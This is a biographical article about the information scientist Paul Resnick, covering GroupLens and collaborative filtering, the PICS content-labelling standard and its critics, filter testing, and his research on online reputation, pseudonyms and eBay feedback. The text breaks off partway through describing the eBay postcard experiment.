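# Paul Resnick: his career and his work on recommender systems, online trust and social media responsibility

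## Education, appointments, honours and current roles

Paul Resnick is an American computer scientist and the Michael D. Cohen Collegiate Professor of Information at the University of Michigan. He works on social computing, the study and design of software through which people inform, judge and deal with one another. In the early 1990s he helped build GroupLens, one of the first recommender systems, which predict which items a person will value and select or rank them accordingly. GroupLens used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's opinion of an item from the opinions of other people, usually those who agreed with that person before. In the late 1990s Resnick turned to reputation systems, which collect and publish feedback on people's past conduct so that strangers can decide whom to trust. eBay's buyer and seller ratings are an example. Since 2018 much of his work has been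 about social media companies and their responsibilities to the public.

Collaborative filtering is a way of making recommendations from other people's opinions, and not every recommender system uses it. For example, a recommender system might suggest a film only because it shares a director with one the viewer liked. The two terms are often used interchangeably, as in *Paul Resnick*, a profile by the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society (MIDAS).

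In 1995 Resnick started a research group at AT&T under the motto "We make it safe, fun, and profitable to interact with strangers." On his website, he calls the motto a pretty good description of the aspiration behind his whole career.

### Education and early posts

Resnick received his bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Michigan in December 1985, according to his October 2024 curriculum vitae (Resnick, 2024). He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a National Science Foundation fellowship and earned a master's degree in 1988 and a doctorate in 1992, both in computer science. His adviser was Thomas Malone, who studies how people and computers coordinate their work.

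Resnick's doctoral thesis, *HyperVoice* (1992), is subtitled "groupware by telephone". Groupware is software that lets people work together, and HyperVoice delivered it over an ordinary phone line. Callers used the keypad to move through messages that others had recorded, and added their own. One application was a shared calendar of events. In related work with Robert Virzi, Resnick designed "skip and scan" menus, which let callers press a key to jump from one choice to the next instead of listening to the whole list.

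After his doctorate, Resnick stayed at MIT as a visiting assistant professor at the Sloan School of Management from September 1992, then as an assistant professor from July 1994 to June 1996. He supervised Mitesh Suchak, a student in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, whose 1994 master's thesis was on a collaborative filter for network news. Resnick joined Bell Laboratories as a senior technical staff member in July 1995 and spent his last year at Sloan on leave. When AT&T split up in 1996, he continued at its new research arm, AT&T Laboratories, until July 1997.

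### At Michigan since 1997

Resnick joined Michigan's School of Information as an associate professor in August 1997, gained tenure in May 2000 and became a full professor in May 2004, at the end of a year's visit to Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2015 he took up his present chair, named after Michael D. Cohen, a scholar of organisations at Michigan whom Resnick describes as a great mentor.

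He has spent much of the time since in administration. He ran the School's doctoral programme from 2012 to 2015, became associate dean for research and faculty affairs in August 2015, and was also interim director of the university's health informatics programme from January 2016 to August 2017. In December 2018 he also became director of the Center for Social Media Responsibility. The University of Michigan School of Information (2022), in *Paul Resnick to take on expanded role at UMSI*, announced that from August 2022 he would continue to run the research office under the new title of associate dean for research and innovation, and would also run the School's online teaching, including a master's degree in applied data science.

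He has also done civic work. From 1997 to 2000 he was the technology representative in the Saguaro Seminar, a group of 33 people whom the Harvard political scientist Robert Putnam convened to find ways to reverse the decline in American civic participation. In 1999 he founded the Community Information Corps, which prepared Michigan students for public interest careers. In 2020 he led the team that built a public dashboard of Covid-19 indicators for the state of Michigan, which had about 15,000 visitors a day that August.

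Resnick lists consulting for Amazon, Netflix and AOL in patent suits between 2003 and 2011, and for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in its case against the website Jerk.com. He was a consultant to Facebook from May 2018 to May 2020, and Facebook also gave $267,979 for a project on crowdsourced judgments of misinformation that he led from May 2019. In October 2018, during the consultancy, the Center issued a report measuring misinformation on social media platforms. Resnick discloses these ties, but the overlap bears on how independent an outside measurement of Facebook can be.

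### Doctoral students

Several people whose theses Resnick chaired became academics and went on studying the same questions. Kelly Garrett (2005) wrote about exposure to controversy in an information society and became a professor of communication at Ohio State University. Garrett and Resnick have kept working together, most recently on a federally funded project about the quality of online news discussions. Cliff Lampe (2006) studied how readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, used one another's ratings of comments. Lampe is now associate dean for academic affairs at Resnick's school, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Leadership team*. Sean Munson (2012), whose thesis was about exposure to political diversity online, became a professor at the University of Washington.

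Tapan Khopkar's 2008 thesis examined how people give and interpret feedback in reputation systems, and Daniel Zhou's 2013 thesis examined how to classify material as liberal or conservative. Resnick's group was working on political exposure well before he began leading the Center, as these theses and those by Garrett and Munson show.

### Honours

Most of Resnick's honours come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, or from its special interest groups.

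| Year | Honour | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | ACM Software System Award | GroupLens; shared with eleven others |
| 2015 | Test of Time Award, ACM group on economics and computation | "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001), with Eric Friedman |
| 2016 | University of Michigan Distinguished Faculty Achievement Award | His record as a senior member of the faculty |
| 2017 | Election to the CHI Academy | Contributions to human-computer interaction |
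| 2019 | Lasting Impact Award, ACM conference on computer-supported cooperative work | The 1994 GroupLens paper |
| 2020 | ACM Fellow | Recommender systems, economics and computation, and online communities |

The CHI (computer-human interaction) Academy is an honorary body within the ACM's special interest group on that subject. Each year the group elects a few researchers whose work has shaped the field. ACM Fellowship is the association's highest grade of membership, limited to about one per cent of members. Both honours recognise a career, while the awards of 2010, 2015 and 2019 recognise particular work, which in two cases was GroupLens. Suchak, whose master's thesis Resnick had supervised at MIT, was among the recipients of the 2010 award.

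The 2015 award, the first that the economics and computation group gave under that name, went to a theoretical paper on what happens when people can drop a bad reputation by opening a new account.

### Roles since 2024

Resnick had almost certainly left the post of associate dean for research and innovation by 30 June 2024, after just under nine years as an associate dean, although his October 2024 curriculum vitae still listed him in the role. The University of Michigan's *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2024), a paper for the June meeting of its governing board, proposed Qiaozhu Mei for the post from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2029. Mei appears in the job on the September 2024 organisation chart, the University of Michigan's *School of Information* (2024), and still held it in late 2026.

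In 2024/25 Resnick visited the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, part of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to work on ways of reducing affective polarisation, the dislike that people feel for those in the opposing political camp. Among other methods, he planned to study bridging algorithms, which give higher scores to content rated well by people who usually disagree with each other. He returned to Harvard during a sabbatical in autumn 2025 and sat in on a class in analytics for public policy taught by Richard Zeckhauser, an economist and longtime co-author.

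As of December 2026 he remains a professor at the School. The University of Michigan School of Information's staff listing, *Paul Resnick*, also describes him as director of an academic program in the Office of the Vice Provost for Undergraduate Education, but does not name the program or give a starting date. The most likely candidate is Talking Maize & Blue, which Resnick leads and which the vice provost, Angela Dillard, helped to set up. The listing does not mention his directorship of the Center, but this is weak evidence that he has given it up.

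### Talking Maize & Blue

Talking Maize & Blue, named after the university's colours, is its programme for teaching students to disagree productively. Resnick calls the aim open inquiry, in which people pursue ideas with curiosity even when the ideas are controversial or flawed. The programme grew out of principles on free expression and diversity of thought that the university's regents adopted in January 2024. A report that accompanied the principles drew comments from more than 4,000 staff, students and alumni. It found that many on campus felt social pressure to censor themselves, especially people with conservative, libertarian or traditionally religious views. One of the committee's subgroups called for a university-wide course, and Dillard convened a task force, chaired by Resnick, to create it. Hindi (2025), in *Resnick*, credits him with designing the programme's main product, an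 online module that every incoming undergraduate must complete.

The module opened on 18 August 2025 and takes about an hour. In the University of Michigan's *Talking Maize & Blue*, an article for the launch, the university describes how it runs. Students first answer questions that start out trivial (does pineapple belong on pizza?) and become serious (is it wrong to eat meat, should hate speech be censored?). They can watch short videos of other students explaining their answers, and they see what share of respondents agree with them. The element Resnick says he is proudest of is a quiz in which students predict that share. Anyone who assumed that nearly everybody thought alike then meets a number that contradicts the assumption. Resnick had tried a game against polarisation before, in a 2023 paper with Ashwin Rajadesingan and others on an online game called *GuesSync!*

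The rest of the module covers the university's practices, such as inviting speakers with differing views and staying neutral as an institution, and then a conversational technique called the Michigan PAUSE (Pause, Appreciate, Understand, Share and Explore). The University of Michigan's *Talking Maize and Blue* adds follow-up activities for classes and an annual Open Inquiry Week.

The university justifies the design with a distinction from the theory of knowledge between echo chambers, where people hear opposing views only as things to discredit, and epistemic bubbles, where they never come across those views, usually by accident. A bubble is easier to burst because exposure may be enough. This reasoning suits the quiz, but it fits the problem in the 2024 report less well, since students who censor themselves often know that others disagree and fear being judged for it. Seeing the true percentage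 would help students who overestimate how alone they are, but it would do little for those who estimate correctly and still expect hostility.

There is little evidence so far on whether the programme works. *Catching Up*, a University of Michigan progress report, gives the number of students invited to take the module, 9,890, but no completion rate and no before-and-after measure of what students believed or how they behaved. Because the module is compulsory for the whole intake, there is also no obvious group of untrained classmates to compare them with. The university says that an April 2026 pilot, which put a daily question on codes in dining-hall napkin holders, was well received, but the report gives no figures for it.

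The team planned three changes to the module for autumn 2026, based on usage data and student feedback. Students would guess how the university handles a situation before learning what it does, and would watch videos of other students working through the PAUSE steps instead of reading about them. They could also choose to chat live online with a student who holds a different opinion, through an outside platform called Sway. Resnick supports the changes because he argues that people are more likely to retain skills when they produce answers and practise than when they only receive information. Research on learning supports that in general, but it cannot show that an hour of practice changes how students talk to one another months later.

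### Generative AI in teaching

Resnick applies the same idea, that students learn by doing the mental work themselves, to generative AI. He calls it "a great tool for learning, and also for avoiding learning", and sees the teacher's problem as how to push students towards the first use. He also thinks that many fields may have to reconsider what they teach. In computing, he expects abstractions, the general ideas programmers use to organise a problem, to remain important. But students may soon not need to be able to read or write formal languages to learn those ideas.

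This is a considerable change from his earlier teaching. With Steve Oney and Chris Brooks, he made a set of online Python courses, released in 2018. By December 2023, the courses had more than 700,000 starts and 200,000 completions. Under their "no magic" principle, students learned an accurate model of how a computer executes code and used it to predict what any given program would do.

In 2025 he began teaching a course called Vibe Coding, named after the slang for building software by telling an AI system what one wants. Undergraduates with little programming experience made web applications, data visualisations and simulations. They used an AI assistant for everything, and Resnick did not expect them to write the code or even read it line by line. He was most pleased by how independently they worked. Students set up their final projects to publish automatically to public servers, and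 many used software libraries he had not introduced.

Those results show that beginners can now produce working software. It is harder to tell whether they also learned the abstractions, since an AI assistant can choose a library or configure a server without the student understanding either, and Resnick reports no test of what they learned. He gathered firmer evidence on an earlier teaching tool, which he built with his doctoral student Iman Yeckehzaare to help students practice with online textbooks by repeating questions at intervals. They found it especially effective to give students credit for each day they used the tool instead of for each question they finished.

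## Filtering by other people's judgments: GroupLens and content labels, 1992 to 1997

In the 1990s Resnick argued that readers should be able to choose whose judgments filter what they see, rather than have a central editor decide for everyone. When people publish more than anyone can read, readers need some kind of filter, and the two obvious kinds work badly. An editor applies one standard to people who want different things. Keyword-matching software can recognise an article's subject, but not whether the article is accurate or funny. Other readers can judge that, and some of them probably have standards close to one's own. If all readers can draw on the opinions of people like themselves, they do not have to agree on a common standard, and nobody needs the power to remove anything.

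Resnick worked on two systems that filtered content using other people's judgments. GroupLens predicted which online discussion articles a reader would like, and researchers regard it as a founding work on recommender systems. PICS, a standard for labelling web pages, let people block pages according to labels from a source they trusted. Critics accused its designers of making censorship easier.

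### The start of GroupLens

Resnick went to the ACM's 1992 conference on computer-supported cooperative work with John Riedl, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota. The keynote speaker, the Japanese social scientist Shumpei Kumon, described a future information economy. The talk inspired them to look for a practical way to use reputations to filter information, according to *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994). They chose to try it on Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards called newsgroups, whose articles passed from server to server with no central site.

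Usenet readers needed better ways to filter articles. By early 1994, Usenet had more than 8,000 newsgroups and carried about 100 megabytes of articles a day, and more than 140,000 people had posted in a two-week period. Some newsgroups had a moderator who approved each article, so one person judged for everybody. Readers could also keep a "kill file" to hide particular authors or subjects, but many found this too cumbersome.

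Resnick's student Mitesh Suchak worked on the project at MIT, and Neophytos Iacovou and Peter Bergstrom worked with Riedl at Minnesota. An earlier program of Suchak's let members of a small group endorse articles for one another under their real names. Seven people tried it at a research laboratory of the oilfield company Schlumberger. The trial suggested that seven might be too few to get the full benefit, and that taking even a few seconds to endorse an article was a burden. The team therefore designed GroupLens for much larger groups of strangers, who used pseudonyms and entered a rating with a keystroke or two.

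Joseph Konstan joined the Minnesota side in 1993. In the summer of 1995, Bradley Miller, David Maltz, Jonathan Herlocker and others helped plan and build a faster version. Riedl, Konstan and Miller then helped found Net Perceptions, which sold the technology from 1996 until 2004. Resnick, who was at AT&T by then, was not a founder.

### How GroupLens predicted a score

After reading an article, a user rated it from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The news-reading program sent the rating to a server called a Better Bit Bureau. The name was a pun on the Better Business Bureau, which later asked the team to stop using it. The server bundled the ratings from each reading session into a message and posted it to a special newsgroup, so Usenet carried them to the other servers. Each server could then predict how much a user would like an article that other people had rated. Some news-reading programs showed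 the prediction as a letter grade or a bar, and one also used it to reorder the discussions. None of the three programs the team adapted hid low-scoring articles.

The predictions relied on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. To measure past agreement between two readers, the server calculated the correlation between their ratings of articles that both had rated. Correlation runs from +1, when their ratings rise and fall exactly together, through 0, when there is no pattern, to −1, when one reader's ratings rise as the other's fall. The server then applied this formula:

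predicted score = reader's mean + Σ [correlation × (other person's rating − that person's mean)] ÷ Σ |correlation|

Here Σ means the sum over everyone who has rated the article, and |correlation| is the correlation with any minus sign removed.

Resnick and his co-authors illustrated the calculation with a reader called Ken, who has not yet seen article 6. Lee and Meg have both rated it.

| Article | Ken | Lee | Meg |
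|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | – |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 6 | ? | 2 | 5 |

Ken and Lee both rated four of the same articles, and each gave them an average of 3. Ken's ratings differ from that average by −2, +2, −1 and +1, and Lee's by +1, −1, +2 and −2. The product of each pair of differences is −2, for a total of −8. The squared differences add up to 10 for each reader, and dividing −8 by 10 gives a correlation of −0.8. Ken and Meg both rated only articles 1 and 2. Both preferred article 2, so their correlation is +1.

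Lee rated article 6 one point below Lee's mean, and Meg rated it two points above hers. Ken's predicted score is therefore 3 + [(−1)(−0.8) + (2)(1)] ÷ 1.8, or 4.56. Lee's low rating raises the prediction because Ken usually likes what Lee dislikes. The same two ratings produce a lower predicted score for a fourth reader, Nan, who had partly agreed with Lee.

Working with differences from the mean also corrects for generous and harsh raters. Suppose two people have identical tastes, but one uses only the scores 3 to 5 and the other only 1 to 3. A 5 from the first becomes a prediction of 3 for the second, which is the highest score that person gives.

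Any two readers with just two rated articles in common will have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1, unless one of them gave both articles the same rating. Meg's perfect correlation with Ken is therefore very weak evidence that they have similar tastes. The later version of GroupLens gave less weight to correlations based on few shared ratings. When only one other person has rated an article, the size of the correlation cancels out of the formula, so someone who barely resembles the reader counts as much as a close match.

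GroupLens departed from the ideal of readers choosing their judges, because its software chose whose ratings to use. Readers did not need to know who the raters were. The team considered this an advantage, since readers could benefit from strangers' opinions and raters could keep their privacy. Readers could still choose a server, at least in principle, because the design was open. Anyone could set up a rival Better Bit Bureau with a different formula, as long as it exchanged ratings in the same format.

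### What the trials found

The 1994 paper mainly described a design that had undergone very little testing. Four people at Minnesota tried an earlier version with a slightly different formula. All four said that the predictions were not much use at first but eventually matched their interests fairly closely. There were no measurements of accuracy. The team also acknowledged a 1990 study by R. B. Allen that cast doubt on the central assumption of GroupLens. Allen had found very small correlations between five people's preferences for newswire articles. The team suggested that a larger group might contain better-matched pairs. They also suggested that people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept separate ratings for each newsgroup.

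A much larger trial began on 8 February 1996 and ran for seven weeks. Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997), in *GroupLens*, reported that 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings and received more than 600,000 predictions, covering 22,862 articles. They compared the personalised predictions with those of a simpler method, which gave every reader the average of all users' ratings. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with readers' actual ratings.

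| Newsgroup | Average of all users | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| rec.humor (jokes) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| rec.food.recipes | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| comp.os.linux.development.system | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Personalised predictions were more accurate than average ratings in all three newsgroups, especially for recipes. Average ratings were almost useless for predicting which recipes a particular person would like, as one might expect when vegetarians and meat-eaters share a newsgroup. In the jokes group, by contrast, many articles were not attempts at humour, and readers largely agreed in disliking them. Predictions based on a single newsgroup were also more accurate than those based on all three, which supports the 1994 team's answer to Allen.

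These correlations are useful but modest. The predictions account for about 38 per cent of the variation in ratings for jokes and 11 per cent for recipes (the squares of the correlations). To check whether readers were simply copying the predictions on the screen, Konstan and colleagues repeated the analysis with users who had rated articles without seeing a prediction, and got the same results.

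The evidence that GroupLens improved people's reading is weaker. Konstan and colleagues found that more people read and rated the articles that others had scored highly, and concluded that users valued the predictions. But an article with a promising subject line might attract both readers and high ratings without GroupLens. More than half of those who signed up stopped rating regularly after a couple of weeks, although many others were still using the system six months after the trial ended.

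### Too few ratings

The main practical problem was a shortage of ratings. In busy newsgroups, users rated as few as 1 or 2 per cent of the articles. This made it hard to find pairs of readers who had rated the same articles, and many articles had no prediction because nobody had rated them yet. New users also had to rate several articles before they got predictions, and many gave up first.

Resnick and his colleagues saw in 1994 that readers had little reason to contribute ratings. Readers who rate articles have a reason to be honest, because false ratings spoil their own predictions, but it is easier to wait for others to rate first. The four Minnesota testers initially included a busy newsgroup about films, but dropped it because none of them was willing to read even a quarter of each day's articles.

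The team also noticed that when an article's first few ratings are too high, more people read it and bring its score down, but when they are too low, the people who would have liked it may never open it. The 1994 paper suggested rewarding people for rating unpopular articles, with money, fame or access to other people's ratings. Resnick later studied the economics of such rewards in his work on reputation.

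Konstan and colleagues preferred to collect ratings without asking for them. They found that the time people spent on an article predicted their interest nearly as well as the scores they typed in. They were also experimenting with "filter-bots", programs that rated every article by simple features such as its length. A filter-bot's ratings counted for a reader only if they had tended to match that reader's own.

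Resnick and his co-authors also warned that their system might break up the "global village" into isolated tribes if people read only what like-minded readers recommended. They thought some division was inevitable, since nobody could read everything, and hoped that people would belong to several groups and carry good ideas between them. This was speculation, and neither trial tested it.

### Whether GroupLens came first

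On his website, Resnick describes GroupLens as "the first academic paper on what are now called recommender systems", while crediting parallel projects. Whether it was the first depends on how broadly one defines the term.

The claim is too strong if the term covers any software that suggests things a person might like. In *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2011), Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan trace the idea back to Grundy, a computerised librarian from the late 1970s. Grundy used a brief interview to assign each user to stereotypes, then recommended books to match, without using other readers' opinions.

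Tapestry, which researchers at Xerox described in 1992, is a closer rival to GroupLens. Its users could comment on documents and search by each other's comments. For example, a reader could ask for articles containing the word "CSCW" that Joe had called excellent. The Xerox team introduced the term "collaborative filtering" for this, and the GroupLens team called their own work similar in spirit. But Tapestry's users had to know whose opinions they valued and write the queries themselves. GroupLens found the relevant people automatically and combined their ratings into one prediction.

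Other researchers were automating the process at about the same time. Ringo, at MIT, recommended music, and a system at Bellcore, a telephone research company, recommended films. The main papers on both came out in 1995. Resnick and colleagues had issued the GroupLens paper as an MIT working paper in March 1994 and presented it at a conference that October. Ringo took an unweighted average of similar users' ratings, and Bellcore's system used a statistical regression, so neither simply copied the GroupLens formula. *Distributing Information for Collaborative Filtering on Usenet Net News* (Maltz, 1994), a master's thesis finished that May, also dealt with ratings on Usenet, but its system gave each article a single score for all readers.

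Resnick's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. GroupLens was the first published system to predict a particular person's ratings automatically from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In their survey, Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan also credit it with introducing this method. Riedl and Konstan had worked on GroupLens, but the publication dates support them. Being published first does not show that the other teams got the idea from GroupLens.

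The name "recommender system" became established a little later. In March 1996 Resnick and the economist Hal Varian organised a workshop at Berkeley called "Collaborative Filtering". A year later they edited a set of articles called "Recommender Systems" for the ACM's magazine. They explained in their introduction that they preferred the new term because the people whose opinions a system uses may never knowingly collaborate with those who receive the recommendations, and because a system may point out good items as well as filter out bad ones. The ACM has held an annual conference on recommender systems since 2007.

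### PICS and the charge of censorship

PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection, applied the same idea to material that people wanted to avoid. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, began the work in 1995, while the US Congress was considering the Communications Decency Act, which would make it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. PICS was meant to be an alternative that let parents control what their children saw while publishers went on publishing. Resnick helped write the standard and chaired its interest group.

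An organisation that wanted to rate websites first published its scales, such as violence from 0 to 4, in a form that computers could read. Anyone, including a page's publisher, could then label the page with a score on each scale. The label could be part of the page, sent with it by the same server or supplied by a separate service called a label bureau. Software on the receiving side compared the label with rules that a parent or teacher had set, and blocked the page if the label broke those rules.

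PICS standardized the format of labels but not their content. A church and a sex education charity could label the same page in opposite ways, and each family could decide which to believe. This came closer than GroupLens to the ideal of readers choosing their judges, because families knew whose labels they were using. Resnick and James Miller argued for this approach in a 1996 article, *PICS: Internet Access Controls Without Censorship*.

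Civil liberties groups disputed the phrase "Without Censorship" in that title. In *Fahrenheit 451.2*, the American Civil Liberties Union (1997) warned that browsers might block all unlabelled pages, which would hurt small publishers and controversial speakers most. It also feared that governments would make labelling compulsory and punish people who labelled their pages wrongly.

In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1997) objected to the design of PICS itself. A PICS filter could run on a family's computer, but it could also run at an employer, an internet provider or a national border, in which case users might never find out that something was missing. Lessig thought this made PICS more dangerous than the law it was supposed to make unnecessary.

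Resnick answered the critics in a public list of questions and answers on PICS and intellectual freedom. He divided filtering into six jobs that different people could do: choosing the scales, assigning the labels, distributing them, writing the software, setting the rules and running the software. He conceded that a government could try to take over any of these jobs, and that PICS made some of them easier to take over. But he argued that the same tools also gave individuals a means of control, which weakened the argument for restricting what people could publish.

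This concedes much of Lessig's technical point. PICS could not ensure that the person who set the rules was also the person whose reading they affected, and governments could use the same flexibility it gave parents. The remaining disagreement was political, over whether a voluntary tool would satisfy legislators or give them something to make compulsory.

Lessig and Resnick later wrote *Zoning Speech on the Internet* (1999) together. It compared ways of enforcing rules online when the same material may be legal for adults but not for children, or legal in one country and banned in another. A law could require senders to find out who and where their readers were, or require labels so that the receiving side could do the blocking, and each approach burdened speech differently. They treated regulation as a real possibility and considered which technical designs would do the least damage.

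PICS had less effect than either side expected. Few publishers labelled their pages, and the consortium replaced the standard in 2009. Governments that wanted to block websites did so without PICS, as did most companies that sold filters to schools and libraries. These companies compiled their own lists of blocked sites and usually kept them secret, so customers had little way of knowing whose judgments they were relying on.

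### A test of commercial filters

Resnick later helped measure how well those filters worked. The question had become more pressing in 2000, when Congress required schools and libraries that took certain federal funds to install filters. Critics feared that software meant to block pornography would also keep teenagers from information about sex and health.

Caroline Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They imitated teenagers' web searches, 24 for health information and 6 for pornography. Sorting the results by content gave them 2,467 health sites and 413 pornographic ones. They ran these sites through seven blocking products at different levels of strictness. Six of the products were common in schools and libraries, and one was made for homes.

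| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The most restrictive setting blocked only four percentage points more pornography than the least restrictive, but about seventeen times as many health sites. The products differed little at the least restrictive setting, so a school's choice of settings mattered much more than its choice of product.

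Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites that came up in some searches on sexuality, such as those for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", compared with an average of 1.4 per cent. A teenager looking for that information at school would usually have had no say in the setting.

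## Reputation and honest feedback among strangers, 1997 to 2012

GroupLens users had little reason to lie, since false ratings would have spoiled their own predictions. Buying from a stranger online is riskier, because the seller can take the money and send nothing, and the cheated buyer may not bother to warn anyone else. Resnick argued that strangers can still deal safely if the way people behave now affects how others treat them later, which Resnick calls "the shadow of the future" on his website, and if people have a reason to report honestly on one another. Much of his work on reputation examined what happens when people can escape the consequences of their behavior by changing their names, or when they gain nothing by telling the truth.

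His main collaborator was Richard Zeckhauser, a professor of political economy at Harvard's Kennedy School, whom he describes as a great mentor. They first published together in 1995, with the economist Christopher Avery, on the potential role of electronic brokers in online trade. In "The Market for Evaluations" (1999), the three returned to the shortage of ratings he had encountered with GroupLens, and devised payments to encourage people to evaluate products early. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) then described reputation systems in general. They thought a good one should help buyers recognise trustworthy sellers, encourage sellers to behave well and discourage dishonest people from taking part. Resnick and Zeckhauser later studied eBay and designed a way to reward honest raters.

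### Cheap pseudonyms

A bad reputation does not punish someone who can discard it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, described a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by pretending to have an eating disorder. When the members found out and expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another group. Members of a different group, for parents of premature babies, discovered a similar impostor and began checking that newcomers were parents. This suspicion put some newcomers off.

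Resnick and Eric Friedman, an economist at Rutgers University, studied the problem with a repeated game in a paper that later won a Test of Time award. Each round pairs players at random, and each player cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up what any name has done before, but not who is behind it.

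If players cannot change their names, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating. Each player cooperates with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 points in the next round, when the opponent cheats in return, so cheating is a bad choice as long as the player will probably still be in the game.

The rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name, be welcomed as a newcomer and cheat again, collecting 2 points every time. The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single malicious person or one accidental move would end cooperation for everyone.

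A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway and become veterans in the next round if they do. Anyone who drops a name with a bad reputation starts again as a newcomer, and veterans cheat newcomers just often enough to make changing names unprofitable.

Letting veterans take from newcomers lowers the average score per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. A name is worth keeping only if veterans do better than newcomers, and taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Honest newcomers are treated this way too, because other players can't tell them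 from cheats who have returned under new names.

Dues take various forms outside the model. New sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and people who traded *Magic* game cards online expected the trader without a reputation to mail a card first. An entry fee also works, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people with less money. Requiring real names would remove the need for dues, but some people, such as members of an AIDS support group, may need to hide their names.

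Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person a single, permanent "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each setting, so that people could stay anonymous without newcomers having to start out distrusted. If a collection of support groups shared one setting, for example, a member could be anonymous in all of them, but an expulsion from one group would be visible in the others. People could still use ordinary disposable names, but others would have good reason to distrust anyone who chose to.

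They used an analogy to explain how to issue such identifiers. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and that they have not applied before, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to other users. The intermediary knows that the applicant has a pseudonym, but not which one. An encryption technique called a blind signature does this electronically. Applicants should wait a random time before using the new name, or the intermediary could use the timing to guess whose it is.

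The scheme assumes that the intermediary can recognise someone who applies twice, which is difficult online. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later proposed "pseudonym parties", which people would attend in person to get one online persona each. Permanent identifiers also make it harder to recover from an honest mistake. Punishment lasts for one round in the model, but a real website may display a bad record for years.

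### Feedback on eBay

eBay was a good place to see whether reputation worked in practice. Buyers paid before they received anything, usually to a seller they had never met. After a sale, each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of comment. Next to each seller's name, eBay displayed a score: the number of different users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback.

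Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, used data from eBay to analyse 36,233 sales of items listed on one day in February 1999. They also followed 1,000 sellers for five months and found that 89 per cent of the buyer-seller pairs traded only once. Most buyers therefore could not rely on their own experience of a seller.

Buyers left feedback on about 52 per cent of sales, although they had nothing obvious to gain from it. Their comments were 99.1 per cent positive, 0.3 per cent neutral and 0.6 per cent negative. Resnick and Zeckhauser suspected that these figures exaggerated how well the sales had gone. They thought many people treated positive feedback as a thank-you note and said nothing when they were unhappy.

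Fear of retaliation may also have discouraged buyers from complaining. Sellers gave negative feedback to 19.4 per cent of buyers who had complained about them, compared with about 1 per cent of buyers overall. When a satisfied seller left positive feedback first, the buyer complained 0.07 per cent of the time, compared with 0.81 per cent when a satisfied seller waited. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a parcel lost in the post can annoy both sides, and sellers who leave prompt feedback may also give better service.

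The feedback still contained useful information. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated the chance that a buyer would report a problem with sellers who had different records:

| Seller's record | eBay's score | Estimated chance of a reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 1.91% |
| 100 positive, none negative | 100 | 0.18% |
| 100 positive, 3 negative | 97 | 0.53% |

Three complaints almost tripled the risk but barely changed the score that buyers saw first. eBay was collecting better information than it displayed.

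The legal scholar Clayton Gillette suggested that the system was inherently biased against negative comments. *e-Reputation*, a law journal article, weighs this against the view of Resnick, Zeckhauser and others that an imperfect system can still work reasonably well. The two views are compatible, since Resnick and Zeckhauser pointed out that sellers might behave well simply because they believed that bad behaviour would ruin them. They also suggested, but had not yet tested, that buyers might be harsher on a seller who already had a complaint, which they called "stoning".

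### The postcard experiment

Other researchers had compared the prices that eBay sellers with different reputations received, but experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or have better goods. To separate the effect of reputation from these differences, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues ran what they described as the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system, reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006).

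One of the co-authors, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000, with one negative comment. He prepared pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name and listed the two lots in different weeks so buyers would not notice the pairing.

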